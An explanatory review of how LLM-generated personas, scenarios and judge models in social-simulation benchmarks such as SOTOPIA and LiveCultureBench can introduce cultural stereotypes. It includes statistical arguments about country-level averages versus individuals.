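# Stereotyped cultural personas in generated social-simulation scenarios

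## How a generated scenario becomes a score

Social-simulation benchmarks test how well a language model handles other people by having it play a character. The model is given an invented character and situation, talks to another character, and is scored on how it behaved. In many designs, language models also write the characters, play the other character and give the scores, so a whole test can run without a human. Early tests paid little attention to which countries their characters came from. More recently, several research groups have added nationalities to test whether a model that behaves acceptably in an American setting also does so in a Japanese or Saudi one. But a model asked to create a Japanese office worker may produce a stereotype, and a judge that holds the same stereotype may then give the highest scores to models that play along with it.

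A *persona* is the written profile a model plays: name, age, job and so on. A *scenario* consists of the setting, the personas and the characters' private goals for one test conversation. The *target agent* is the model under test, a *partner agent* is any other character played by a model, and the *judge* is the model that reads the finished conversation and scores it.

### One episode from start to finish

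Much of the field builds on the design in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023). In one episode from its appendix, two death-row inmates who are close friends have a few minutes to talk before one of them goes to the execution chamber. Sasha Ramirez is a 42-year-old police officer, outgoing yet anxious. Lily Greenberg is a 45-year-old lawyer who strongly respects rules. Sasha's private goal is to persuade Lily to confess, since a confession could reduce the sentence from execution to life in prison. Lily's private goal is to avoid confessing, because she believes she is innocent. Sasha's secret is that she once covered up her brother's crime.

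Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for a list of fictional characters and gave it the attributes to fill in. They then prompted it for a secret and a piece of public information for each character. After they corrected the few profiles that contradicted themselves, they had 40. GPT-4 also wrote the relationships between characters, and 90 situations with a goal for each side. To vary the situations, the team gave it short vignettes from older datasets, including one of haggling on the classified-ads site Craigslist. They checked every situation by hand and discarded a tenth. Their checklist covered plausibility, gender neutrality and whether the required relationship made sense, but not culture.

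Each situation was then matched with five pairs of characters, giving 450 combinations. The sampling was based on the characters' relationships and little else, which is presumably why one scenario puts a police officer and a lawyer on death row together.

The two players take up to 20 turns in total. At each turn a player can speak, make a gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few basics, and strangers see nothing. Neither player sees the other's goal. Sasha opens by telling Lily about her brother's crime. Lily praises her courage and declines to confess. The judge reads the conversation and both goals, then gives each character seven whole-number scores, each with a written reason. An opening like Sasha's loses points for failing to keep a secret.

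### A cast with no stated nationality

A SOTOPIA persona lists name, gender, pronouns, age, occupation, personality traits, moral values, personal values, decision-making style, public information and a secret. It has no field for nationality or ethnicity, but the names give some idea of the cast. A public copy of the profiles, *Sotopia artifacts*, contains 20 men, 18 women and two nonbinary characters, which matches the paper. Thirty-one of the 40 have surnames such as Smith, Thompson or Hawkins. Five have Hispanic surnames, and the other four are Rousseau, Heinz, O'Malley and Greenberg. None of the characters has an East Asian, South Asian, Arab or African surname.

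Surnames are weak evidence of ancestry, since many Black Americans are called Williams or Jackson. But the setting also looks a lot like the United States, even when a persona has no stated nationality. The cast includes a district attorney and a high school principal, prices are in dollars, and second-hand goods come from Craigslist.

There are too few minority characters to show whether they follow a stereotype. Two of the five with Hispanic surnames have secrets that involve crime: Ramirez covered for her brother, and the district attorney, Esmeralda Solis, has affairs with criminals. Two out of five is on the high side, since most of the 40 secrets involve no crime (one character has a hidden tattoo, another a secret greenhouse). But characters with other surnames have such secrets too: Giselle Rousseau sells forged paintings, Donovan Reeves leaks classified information and Jaxon Prentice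 fabricated evidence.

### The seven scores

The table shows the range of each score and the correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between GPT-4's scores and human raters' scores. They calculated the correlation separately for characters played by models and characters played by humans. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 would mean none.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Correlation, model players | Correlation, human players |
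|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the persona | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie grew better or worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses | 0.62 | 0.34 |
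| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets | 0.22 | no figure |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of morals or law | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The overall score is the mean of the seven dimension scores, as *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly. The formula doesn't rescale the dimensions, so the highest possible score is 40/7, or about 5.7. Culture can affect any of the seven (what counts as damage to a friendship, for instance), but it most directly affects social rules and believability.

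Zhou and colleagues define social rules broadly, including norms and rituals as well as laws, and give the example of speaking loudly in a library. GPT-4, acting as the judge, received a narrower instruction to evaluate "whether the agent violates any moral rules or laws". The instruction doesn't mention etiquette or specify whose morals and laws apply, so GPT-4 has to rely on its training for those.

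The human raters had guidelines with worked examples. In one, Ethan keeps negotiating after Ava has already offered him a pizza and a dessert. Under the guidelines, this is impolite and a slightly negative score is acceptable. But whether it is rude or normal to keep negotiating at that point depends on local custom, and the personas don't include where Ethan and Ava live. Bad manners can lower the score only a little, because −10 stands for a felony. Under the same guidelines, −8 is too harsh for a man who took more than his fair share when dividing possessions.

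The judge assesses believability by checking naturalness and consistency. For naturalness, it checks whether the character is confused about its own identity, repeats the other's words for no reason, or is "being overly polite considering the context". Societies differ on how much politeness is too much, so a judge with American habits could mark down a courteous refusal that a Japanese reader would find ordinary. For consistency, the judge compares the character's actions with its persona, which in SOTOPIA means its personality and values. Once a designer adds a nationality to the persona, the judge must also decide whether the character's behaviour fits that nationality, which requires some idea of how people of that nationality behave.

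A later version, *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025), penalizes stepping out of character more heavily. Goel and Zhu chained up to 40 episodes together, with the same 40 characters, and found that GPT-4's believability scores were too high late in the chain. They added a checklist of eight faults, including inconsistency with the assigned traits, and each fault deducts five points out of ten. This rule makes sense for catching a model that starts imitating its partner, but an agent that played a stereotyped persona as an individual would also lose five points.

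### How far the judge agreed with people

Zhou and colleagues validated GPT-4 as a judge on about 200 episodes, each rated by two people from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. For model players, GPT-4's social-rules scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the human scores, so they accounted for only about 11% of the variation in them. For believability the share was about 20%. GPT-4 was also more lenient than the human raters. Its average social-rules scores for three models were −0.07, −0.08 and −0.11, while human raters, working on a smaller sample, gave the same models −0.36, −0.59 and −0.67. On believability it gave Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, 8.10 where people gave 4.28. When the team added a description of each band of the scale to the judge's prompt, the correlation on social rules went from 0.33 to −0.59, probably because there were so few violations to correlate.

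The human raters' agreement, corrected for guessing and with the scale cut into five bands, was 0.75 for social rules but only 0.20 for believability. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because raters who see hardly any violations will agree on zero nearly every time. Only 43 of 235 applicants were accepted as raters, and one condition was that their ratings correlated with the team's own. That is a sensible way to get careful work, but it also removes people who read the conversations differently, which would exclude some cultural differences in judgement.

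These results date from 2023, and judges have since improved on at least one of the two scores. In *Sentipolis* (2026), another simulation with its own version of the scores, newer model judges agreed well with graduate-level linguists on believability (0.73, where 1 is perfect). The study has no usable agreement figure for social rules because its sample contained almost no violations. Recorded violations were also rare in *SocialGym* (2026), which applied the SOTOPIA scores to 4,588 episodes of multiplayer games. The social-rules score was 0 almost everywhere because lying within a game did not count as a breach. Scores are not always near 0, and *AURA* (2026) reports an average of −2.13 over 36 simulated conversations. But a test sample with few violations cannot show whether a judge would recognise one.

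This rarity also affects rankings. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 had an overall score of 3.31 and the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, had 1.87. Believability accounts for 0.44 of the 1.44 gap, and social rules for 0.003. Of the two scores through which culture mostly enters, only believability could change a model's ranking, and it was also the one on which human raters agreed least.

Researchers now train models on these scores, so errors in the judge can affect new models as well as reported results. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. On hard tasks, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71, while human raters gave it 4.29. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) built all seven dimensions into the training reward. If the judge's scores reflect a mistaken standard of good manners, a model trained this way could learn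 that standard.

### Why designers added cultures

A *cultural label* is the word in a persona that places it in a culture, usually a country or nationality. One reason for adding labels, given by Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) in *SocialCC*, is that companies deploy language models worldwide, and a misread custom can give offence in customer service, diplomacy or online teaching. They wrote 3,060 scenarios for 60 countries, with a nationality in every profile.

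Another reason is that leaving culture unlabelled does not make a scenario neutral. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) cite evidence that models lean towards Western, educated and rich societies. They rewrote SOTOPIA-style scenarios so that a character named Anthony became Henrik or Kenji. In *LiveCultureBench*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier simulated towns were culturally homogeneous, and their judge checks each resident's behaviour against the resident's nationality.

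Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) argue in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* that a quiz about customs would not be an adequate test, because people learn most norms by dealing with one another and seldom state them. A model may be able to state a rule and still fail to recognize when it applies. This is a good argument for testing by conversation, but it also means that someone must first write the rules down as a *norm list*, a set of rules of conduct attributed to a culture, which designers use to build or score scenarios.

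### Where a stereotype can get in

A *stereotype* is a trait or rule that someone attributes to a person only because of the person's group. Suppose a persona reads "Marta, 41, German, tax adviser", and the model playing her colleague infers from "German" that she will take offence if he is two minutes late. This inference is a stereotype even if Marta does hate lateness, because nothing about Marta herself supports it.

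*Flattening* means showing less variety among the members of a group than real members have. For example, a designer asks for twenty Brazilians and gets twenty talkative football fans, though twenty real Brazilians would include a few who are shy or find football dull. Flattening can be detected only by looking at the whole batch of profiles. *Caricature* means exaggerating the traits that are supposed to set a group apart. An English persona who apologises in every line is a caricature, even if English people apologise often.

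Any of these can enter a benchmark through the persona, the scenario or the judge's rule. For example, in one SOTOPIA situation, Zane Bennett, a graphic designer, is selling a new phone for $650. His target price is $610 and the buyer's is $454. The seller could instead be Tarek, a graphic designer from Egypt.

The model that writes the persona may add that Tarek is loud and loves to bargain. An agent that plays him as a quiet man with a fixed price will then lose points for consistency. Or the persona may stay as plain as Zane's while the scenario introduces the stereotype, by moving the sale from a website to a bazaar and giving the buyer the added goal of accepting tea before naming a price. This changes the test, but none of the seven scores would reflect the change, because all of them measure behavior within the given setting. Finally, the persona and the setting may both be unremarkable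 while the judge applies a rule that Egyptians expect haggling. Even if Tarek would see nothing wrong with a buyer paying the asking price, the buyer then loses points for it.

Human checks can catch some of this. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen had a model write 1,264 scenarios for five countries and showed 100 of them to people from those cultures, who judged 90% of those to be free of stereotyping. Most of the flagged scenarios concerned the roles given to Japanese women. Such a check covers the persona and the setting one scenario at a time, so it can miss flattening, and the judge's verdicts need a separate test. Checking matters most when one model, or one norm list, supplies the persona, the scenario and the rule. The errors are then consistent with one another, and an agent that acts out the stereotype scores well throughout. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4 might carry social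 stereotypes into SOTOPIA's automatic scores, and left the question of when that happens to later work.

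## What a country average says about one person

A designer who gives an Egyptian character Egyptian customs assumes that a country's average is a good guide to the people who live there. This is plausible because schools, laws and mass media mostly follow national borders, and for most of history few people could afford to cross them, so people in the same country tended to become alike. But people and films now cross borders cheaply, and many borders never matched a culture. The British, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

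Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, review the arguments for and against treating a country as a culture. They say doing so requires people within a country to have similar values and people in different countries to have different ones.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Taras and colleagues tested these conditions by pooling 558 studies that used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which covers four values: acceptance of unequal power ("power distance"), preference for acting as an individual, preference for achievement and competition over care and warm relationships ("masculinity"), and unease in unclear situations. Across 32 countries and regions, differences between countries made up 16–21% of the variance (the spread in scores), depending on the value, and differences within countries made up the other 79–84%.

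Country probably accounts for a smaller share of the variation among individuals than among these samples, because each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers, and averaging hides the differences among the people in it. Hofstede acknowledged that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in answers in his own survey data. That figure may be too low, since people answer questionnaires somewhat erratically and this noise counts as variation within countries.

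Occupation sometimes predicted values better than country did. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half the variance in power distance, though country explained more of the variance in masculinity (18.5%, against 12.8% for occupation). A persona's job may therefore predict how the character treats a boss better than its nationality does. Taras and colleagues write that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

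Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, got a similar result with other questionnaires. They used three datasets, the largest with 84,887 people from 62 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity, roughly the importance of obedience, politeness and not upsetting others, looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share. This exception matters for social-simulation benchmarks because a score for social rules largely measures conformity.

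In *Personality traits across countries*, Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) expected personality traits to differ only slightly between countries, and data from 130,602 people in 22 countries supported this. But everyone answered online and in English, which may have left out the people who differ most.

All these results concern values and personality, while a norm list consists mostly of customs, such as when to take off one's shoes. Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best way to group people when it comes to customs and language.

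### Two people picked at random

The share of variance can be translated into a prediction about pairs of people. Suppose people in country A mind lateness more, on average, than people in country B, by half a standard deviation. (The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is roughly how far a typical person is from their own country's average.) Suppose also that scores in both countries follow a bell curve with the same spread.

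If we pick one person at random from each country and subtract B's score from A's, the difference averages 0.5. Because the two people are picked independently, the variances of their scores add, so the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Zero is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35 standard deviations below the average difference, and about 36% of a bell curve lies below that point. So in about 36% of pairs, the person from B minds lateness more, even though country A has the higher average. If the countries had the same average, the figure would be 50%.

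Half a standard deviation is a realistic gap between two countries' averages. If 20% of the variance lies between countries, the median gap between two randomly chosen countries is about 0.48 standard deviations. If the share is 4.2%, the median gap is 0.2. With a gap that small, in 44% of pairs made up of one person from each country, the person from the country with the lower average scores higher. Even with a gap of a full standard deviation, this happens in 24% of pairs.

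In a benchmark of 100 scenarios that each pair a character from A with one from B, the character from B should therefore be stricter about time in about 36. If the designer makes the character from A stricter in all 100, each scenario looks plausible by itself, but the set greatly exaggerates the difference between the countries.

### The dispute over Hofstede's averages

Hofstede calculated his national scores from surveys of IBM employees and published them in 1980. In *Hofstede's Identification of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002), Brendan McSweeney disputed that questionnaires from one company could reveal the culture of a whole nation and objected to treating national culture as the single cause of what people do within a nation.

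Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between nations, and that IBM was useful for this because its employees made unusually well-matched samples. He had also given some of the same questions to 362 managers from outside IBM, who came from about 30 countries and were attending a business school in Lausanne. They all answered in English, and the main country differences appeared again, so a quirk of IBM or of the translations could not explain them. By 2001 he counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data, including national income and income inequality. He conceded that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but called them "better than nothing". He also denied having a rigid theory, writing that culture and its dimensions were constructs that researchers should drop once they stop explaining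 and predicting behaviour.

The correlations are good evidence that the scores aren't meaningless, but we can infer little about individuals from them. Suppose two countries differ by 0.2 standard deviations and a researcher surveys 1,000 people in each. The researcher will almost certainly detect the gap, because individual differences mostly cancel out in the averages and the gap is more than four times its standard error. But if we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country will have the higher score 44% of the time.

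Treating a group's average as a description of its members is called the ecological fallacy. McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) discusses this fallacy and cites a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country accounted for roughly 2–4% of the differences in individual values. Hofstede himself had stressed that his model was suitable only for comparing nations, so a designer who turns a high national score for individualism into an individualistic character is using the scores in a way he advised against.

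### A fully typical character is untypical

A further problem with norm lists is that few people may hold every norm on a list, even when each norm is accurate for most people. Suppose that 80% of a country's people hold each of five norms, and that holding some of them makes a person neither more nor less likely to hold the others. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, hold all five. The other two thirds depart from at least one norm, most often exactly one. With ten norms, only about 11% hold them all. A character who follows the whole list is therefore unusual.

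Real norms are seldom independent. Someone who insists on formal greetings may also insist on deference to elders. Suppose half the country is traditional and each person in that half has a 95% chance of holding each of five norms, while each person in the other half has a 65% chance. Each norm still has 80% support overall, but the share who hold all five rises to 44%, from 33% if the norms were independent. If exactly the same people held every norm, it would be 80%. Norms can also compete, and in the extreme case everyone rejects exactly one of the five and nobody holds them all. To estimate how many people hold all five, a designer therefore needs data on which norms the same people hold, as well as the five percentages.

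Combining several norms in one character is much less of a problem when nearly everyone follows each of them. If 98% of people hold each of five independent norms, about 90% hold all five. A Japanese host who expects guests to take off their shoes is therefore a safer choice than one who avoids all open disagreement.

### When beliefs about a country are wrong

The country averages so far have been accurate, but a model that writes a persona may rely on popular beliefs about what a nation is like. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 traits. The researchers compared these descriptions with personality questionnaires that people had filled in about themselves or about someone they knew well.

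The beliefs were consistent within each culture once the team averaged them over about 81 raters, but they hardly matched the measurements, with a median correlation of 0.04. They also exaggerated the differences between cultures. Raters put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, while the largest measured gap between any two cultures was 8 points. The comparison is rough, because the first scale is based on the spread of raters' opinions and the second on the spread of personalities. But even with a gap of 8 points, a random person from the lower-scoring culture would score higher than a random person from the other culture about 29% of the time. However, Terracciano and colleagues note that common beliefs about men and women do match measured differences, though these are small.

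The main objection is that people may rate themselves against those around them. A punctual person in a punctual country would then give an average answer, and the national average would hide a real difference. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan examined this in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* and found that behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with people's ratings of themselves or their peers. McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, defended the personality measurements and collected new descriptions from 3,323 people in 26 cultures. These agreed with the earlier stereotypes and were again only weakly related to measured personality. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out such comparison effects in their data, but their data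 concerned values. The question seems least settled for conscientiousness, which includes punctuality and diligence, both common subjects of national stereotypes.

A language model could pick up national stereotypes from text that never states them. In *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, people judged the personality of imagined speakers who used the most typically Canadian or American words. Across 30 traits, the differences between the two imagined speakers correlated at 0.85 with the differences between the national stereotypes. Direct ratings of people don't support these stereotypes, however. When Canadians and Americans rated a compatriot they knew well, the average personality profiles were the same, according to a later review, *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*.

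### Culture as something people do

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) raises an objection that would apply even to accurate norm lists. Many datasets of cultural knowledge consist of statements, extracted from online text, that a certain group widely accepts a certain belief. The paper's analysis of these statements starts from how words signal identity. An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" is probably from the Midwest. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" itself becomes a belief, and such beliefs can outlast the facts behind them. People still describe the "authentic" Pittsburgher in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

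Text about cultures is full of beliefs of this second kind. It reflects the outlook of whoever wrote it, perhaps someone posting about culture shock, and omits habits that nobody thinks worth mentioning. *Culture is Not Trivia* concludes that datasets built from such text can contain only stereotypes. The paper follows the linguist William Labov in using "stereotype" for any form of speech that people comment on, so a stereotype can be true, as "Midwesterners say pop" is. The argument does show a bias in which facts the datasets include. It applies less strongly to surveys that ask people about their own conduct.

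The paper's broader claim is that people create culture by interacting. One example is an exchange between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her, because Lupe's Spanish isn't that good. By speaking Spanish, Lupe is claiming to be authentically Mexican, and Patricia disputes the claim. Both treat Spanish as important to being Mexican. A norm list might include "Mexican Americans value Spanish", but nobody could predict Patricia's reply from it without knowing about the rivalry.

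Characters in a simulated conversation can also argue over a custom or use it ironically, but the judge will miss much of this if it checks the conversation against a fixed list of norms. It could count Patricia's refusal to speak Spanish as a breach of Mexican American norms, although her refusal makes sense only because she shares them.

### Why designers still generalise

A large simulation has to generalise about groups, because a persona has room for only so many details and nobody can interview a real person for each of several thousand scenarios. *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers this argument, along with the possibility that some flattening may even help, in the way that statisticians simplify a model to stop it from fitting noise. Li and colleagues accept that abstraction is necessary, but object that language models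 do it without representing how beliefs and values vary jointly with age, race, class and experience of institutions. In practice, representing this would mean drawing a 60-year-old farmer and a 25-year-old programmer from different parts of the same country's distribution, instead of giving both the national average.

How much variety a simulation needs also depends on its purpose. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, point to Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, in which segregated neighbourhoods appear even when all residents follow the same simple rule. Other questions, especially about how widely behaviour varies, need agents that differ as much as people do. By the same reasoning, one conventional character is enough to test whether a model can notice a custom and adapt to it, but a score meant to show how well the model deals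 with Egyptians in general needs a realistic range of Egyptians.

If a persona leaves out culture, the model falls back on its Western default. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this default is also young and politically liberal. But it also warns that a short demographic label such as "a 40-year old Hispanic man" can lead a model to assume the most common subgroup of that population. It recommends descriptions that include more of the details that vary between real people.

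*Culture is Not Trivia* suggests the more modest goal of localisation, in which designers specify the task and the users before deciding which differences matter. For a health-care chatbot, users' medical literacy may be more useful than their nationality. A benchmark designer could likewise choose a specific setting, such as a family dinner or a job interview, and collect norms for it from people who know it.

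### When an accurate figure becomes a stereotype

Avoiding every group difference would also make a simulation less accurate. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Fortune 500 chief executives. About 90% of them were men in 2024, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women would be wrong. The researchers define a stereotype as too little variety combined with a systematic inaccuracy about the group. A character with a trait that people in their country do have on average would therefore not count as a stereotype. This is a problem for a benchmark, because an accurate average can still lead to a mistake about one person.

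Suppose that 80% of hosts in a country mind when a guest arrives late. If a designer asks a model for one host, a host who minds is the best single guess. If the designer asks twenty times, the model may make the same guess each time. Each guess is reasonable on its own, but the resulting group would have no hosts who don't mind, whereas a random sample of twenty real hosts would include about four.

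Details about the individual should change the guess. Suppose the host's persona includes the detail that she is often late herself, as are 10% of the hosts who mind lateness and 40% of those who don't. Of 1,000 hosts, 800 mind, and 80 of these are often late. The other 200 don't mind, and 80 of them are often late too. So the chance that this host minds is 50%. An agent that still assumes she will take offence is stereotyping her, even if its statistic is accurate, because it relies on her nationality and ignores the other information about her.

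Acting on the group figure can still be sensible when a mistake would do little harm. A guest who knows only the host's country should try to be on time, because punctuality will rarely upset a host who wouldn't have minded a delay. There is less reason for a judge to rely on the group figure, since it has the whole conversation, including the host's reaction. If it deducts points for lateness in every case, it will be wrong about one host in five even when the national figure is exactly right.

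## A simulated town that assigns norms by nationality

*LiveCultureBench* is the clearest published case of a judge that applies a group's rules to individuals. Pham and colleagues released it in March 2026 and presented it in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A language model plays one resident of a simulated town for a day, and the judge counts how often the resident breaks norms listed for their nationality. Because the paper includes its prompts and population tables, we can trace a norm from the social media comment it came from to the point deducted for breaking it.

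### A day in the town

The town has 110 locations connected by paths, including 22 apartments, 20 offices, 20 restaurants and four gyms. It has 1,000 residents, each with an age, gender, nationality, occupation, family role and set of relationships. One resident is the target agent. Before the day begins, a model generates an overall goal for the target, such as balancing work with an active social life, and a series of errands, each with a type of location and a time window.

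The day runs from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. in half-hour steps. At each step the target chooses one action. It can walk to a neighbouring location, talk to someone, use its phone, wait, or do something specific to the place, such as ordering food. During a conversation, each step lasts only five minutes.

The other 999 residents are partner agents. Pham and colleagues give them the target's profile and the norms that apply to the target at that location, and instruct them to "entice the target agent into violating these norms". The partner agents are also meant to be hard to cooperate with and occasionally rude in conversation, while remaining believable.

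The judge sees the norms too, but the target doesn't. The target's prompts contain its profile, plans and surroundings, and one includes a note that it needn't be polite all the time. A target labelled Greek therefore has to infer from that label which customs to follow. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows Greek customs without being reminded of them, but it also rewards the model for treating the label as the most important fact about the character.

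Some of the temptations are realistic. If a friend starts talking loudly in a hospital waiting room, a considerate patient won't join in, because other patients want quiet. But many customs exist for the benefit of the people present, who can waive them. If a host insists that a guest keep her shoes on, she usually does so out of politeness. In this town, the host's insistence would count as a temptation, and the guest could lose points for giving in.

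### How the town counts violations

At each step, the judge goes through the norms listed for the target's nationality at the current location. For each norm it gives a 1 if the target has just violated it and a 0 if not. With k norms on the list, the violation rate at step t is the share that the target violated:

V_t = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k) / k

If the list is empty, V_t is 0. The figure for the whole day is the average of V_t over all the steps.

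Suppose a resident labelled Scottish eats at a restaurant, where the Scottish list has eight norms. She complains loudly about the soup and leaves without tipping. The judge decides she has broken two of the eight norms, so V_t = 2/8 = 0.25. If the day has only three other steps, with rates of 0, 0.10 and 0, her average is 0.35/4, or about 0.09.

Every norm has the same weight in this formula, so the missing tip counts against her as much as the complaint. The formula also averages over steps rather than minutes. An hour of conversation is 12 steps and an hour at a desk is two, so an hour the target spends with people who are tempting it counts six times as much as an hour of work.

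### Where the norms come from

The norms come from *CultureBank*, a database of about 23,000 entries that Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built from TikTok and Reddit comments to capture everyday customs that encyclopedias miss. For the TikTok half, they collected 720,000 English comments on posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". One model picked out the comments about culture, and another turned these into structured entries with a group, a setting and a behaviour. The team then clustered similar entries, dropped clusters with fewer than five entries, and used a third model to summarise each remaining cluster as a single entry.

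Two of the prompts make caricature more likely. In the extraction prompt, Shi and colleagues ask for traits "not typically seen in other cultures" and exclude widespread practices, so the database mostly omits what Scots share with other people. In the summarising prompt, they ask for only the dominant opinion when comments conflict. They also acknowledge that comments about culture shock may overstate cultural differences.

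The researchers tried to preserve some disagreement by giving each entry an agreement level, the share of the underlying comments that agreed with it. An entry about Australians not tipping has a level of 0.5. Another, about South Africans being frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes, has a level of 0.1 and remained in the database even though most of the comments contradicted it.

These levels are rough. In Shi and colleagues' TikTok test set, 79% of the entries came from clusters of 20 or fewer, and the people commenting on a group may not belong to it. But the levels are the database's most direct evidence of variation within a group, and the town's violation formula doesn't use them, so a norm that half the commenters dispute counts as much as one they all accept.

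Models wrote the norms, although Pham and colleagues describe them as human-annotated. People reviewed only the entries flagged as possibly offensive, plus a random sample of 200 to assess quality. Four annotators found about 85% of the sample meaningful and about 94% traceable, meaning related information existed online. They did not check whether the entries were true, because self-reported customs are hard to verify.

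The town has 4,781 norms for English residents, 3,369 for Filipinos, 711 for Vietnamese and 346 for Scots. The formula divides by the number of norms, so a longer list doesn't automatically mean a worse score, but each verdict matters more on a short list. If a restaurant had three Scottish norms and 41 English ones, a single violation would give a Scottish target a rate of 33% and an English target 2%. One badly chosen norm could therefore distort the Scottish results.

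Even 346 may be an overestimate. The counts for the town's 11 nationalities add up to 23,798, but CultureBank has only 22,990 entries, and these cover hundreds of groups, from Rwandans to Californians. Either the counts include some norms more than once, perhaps because they apply at several locations, or the team split entries into several norms.

### The nationalities are ancestries

Pham and colleagues based the residents on census data for Melbourne, which they chose partly because the city is "not overly dominated by Western cultures". The census variables listed in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Cultural diversity* include ancestry, country of birth and Australian citizenship, but none is called nationality. The town's "nationality" percentages match the ancestry percentages in the bureau's *Melbourne*, a summary of the 2021 census. The table compares the five largest groups.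 Its birthplace figures are for Greater Melbourne, a slightly larger area, and come from another of the bureau's census summaries, *People in Greater Melbourne who were born in Scotland*.

| Label | "Nationality" in the town | Ancestry in the census | Share of people with this ancestry who were born in Australia | Norms in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.8% | 24.8% | 82% | 4,781 |
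| Australian | 22.5% | 22.5% | 96% | 2,939 |
| Chinese | 8.8% | 8.8% | no figure | 2,869 |
| Irish | 8.2% | 8.2% | 86% | 1,171 |
| Scottish | 6.9% | 6.9% | 84% | 346 |

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander ancestries* (2022) describes ancestry as a place or cultural group that often reflects where someone's parents, grandparents or earlier forebears were born. People could report two ancestries in 2021, so someone who wrote both "English" and "Australian" counts toward both percentages. Each resident of the simulated town has only one label and therefore one list of norms.

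The difference between ancestry and nationality is large. About 81% of people in Greater Melbourne are Australian citizens, but only about 25% of the town's residents are labeled Australian. (The table lists 22.5%, but the town's percentages add up to 89.9%, so the program rescales them.) The same rescaling gives about 276 English and 77 Scottish residents out of 1,000. If the label meant country of birth, there would be about 27 English and four Scottish residents.

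So most of the real people represented by the "Scottish" label are Australians. Of the 349,731 people in Greater Melbourne with Scottish ancestry, 293,699 were born in Australia and only 18,321, or 5%, in Scotland. Suppose the woman who left no tip is a 28-year-old accountant from Melbourne whose great-grandfather came from Glasgow, and that the Scottish list includes tipping while the Australian list includes not tipping. She then violates a norm by doing what is normal in the city where she grew up. If a colleague labeled Australian also left no tip, the judge would find no violation.

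People can keep their family's customs without having been born in the country the family came from. *Using linked Census ancestry data to examine all-cause mortality by ethnicity* notes that only 27% of Australians who reported Lebanese ancestry in 2021 were born in Lebanon, but 57% speak Arabic at home. The nationality label is probably also more informative for the town's Vietnamese residents, since they make up 2.5% of its nationality table and 2.0% of Melbourne's population was born in Vietnam. But ancestry is a poor guide for many others. The Australian Bureau of Statistics cautions that many Australians have origins that don't relate to their current ethnic identity, and that ancestry alone should be used only as a broad measure of diversity.

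The town also has no Indians, although India is the most common overseas birthplace in Melbourne, accounting for 5.1% of the population. Pham and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to collect norms for more cultures.

### Residents assembled at random

Among Melburnians, ancestry correlates with age, name and family. The town loses most of these correlations because it draws nationality, age and gender separately. For example, people born in Scotland who live in Greater Melbourne have a median age of 61, but a Scottish resident of the town is as likely to be 22 as any other resident. The town is also younger than the city. Residents aged 25 to 29 make up 20% of the town, about twice their share among Melburnians in the town's overall age range.

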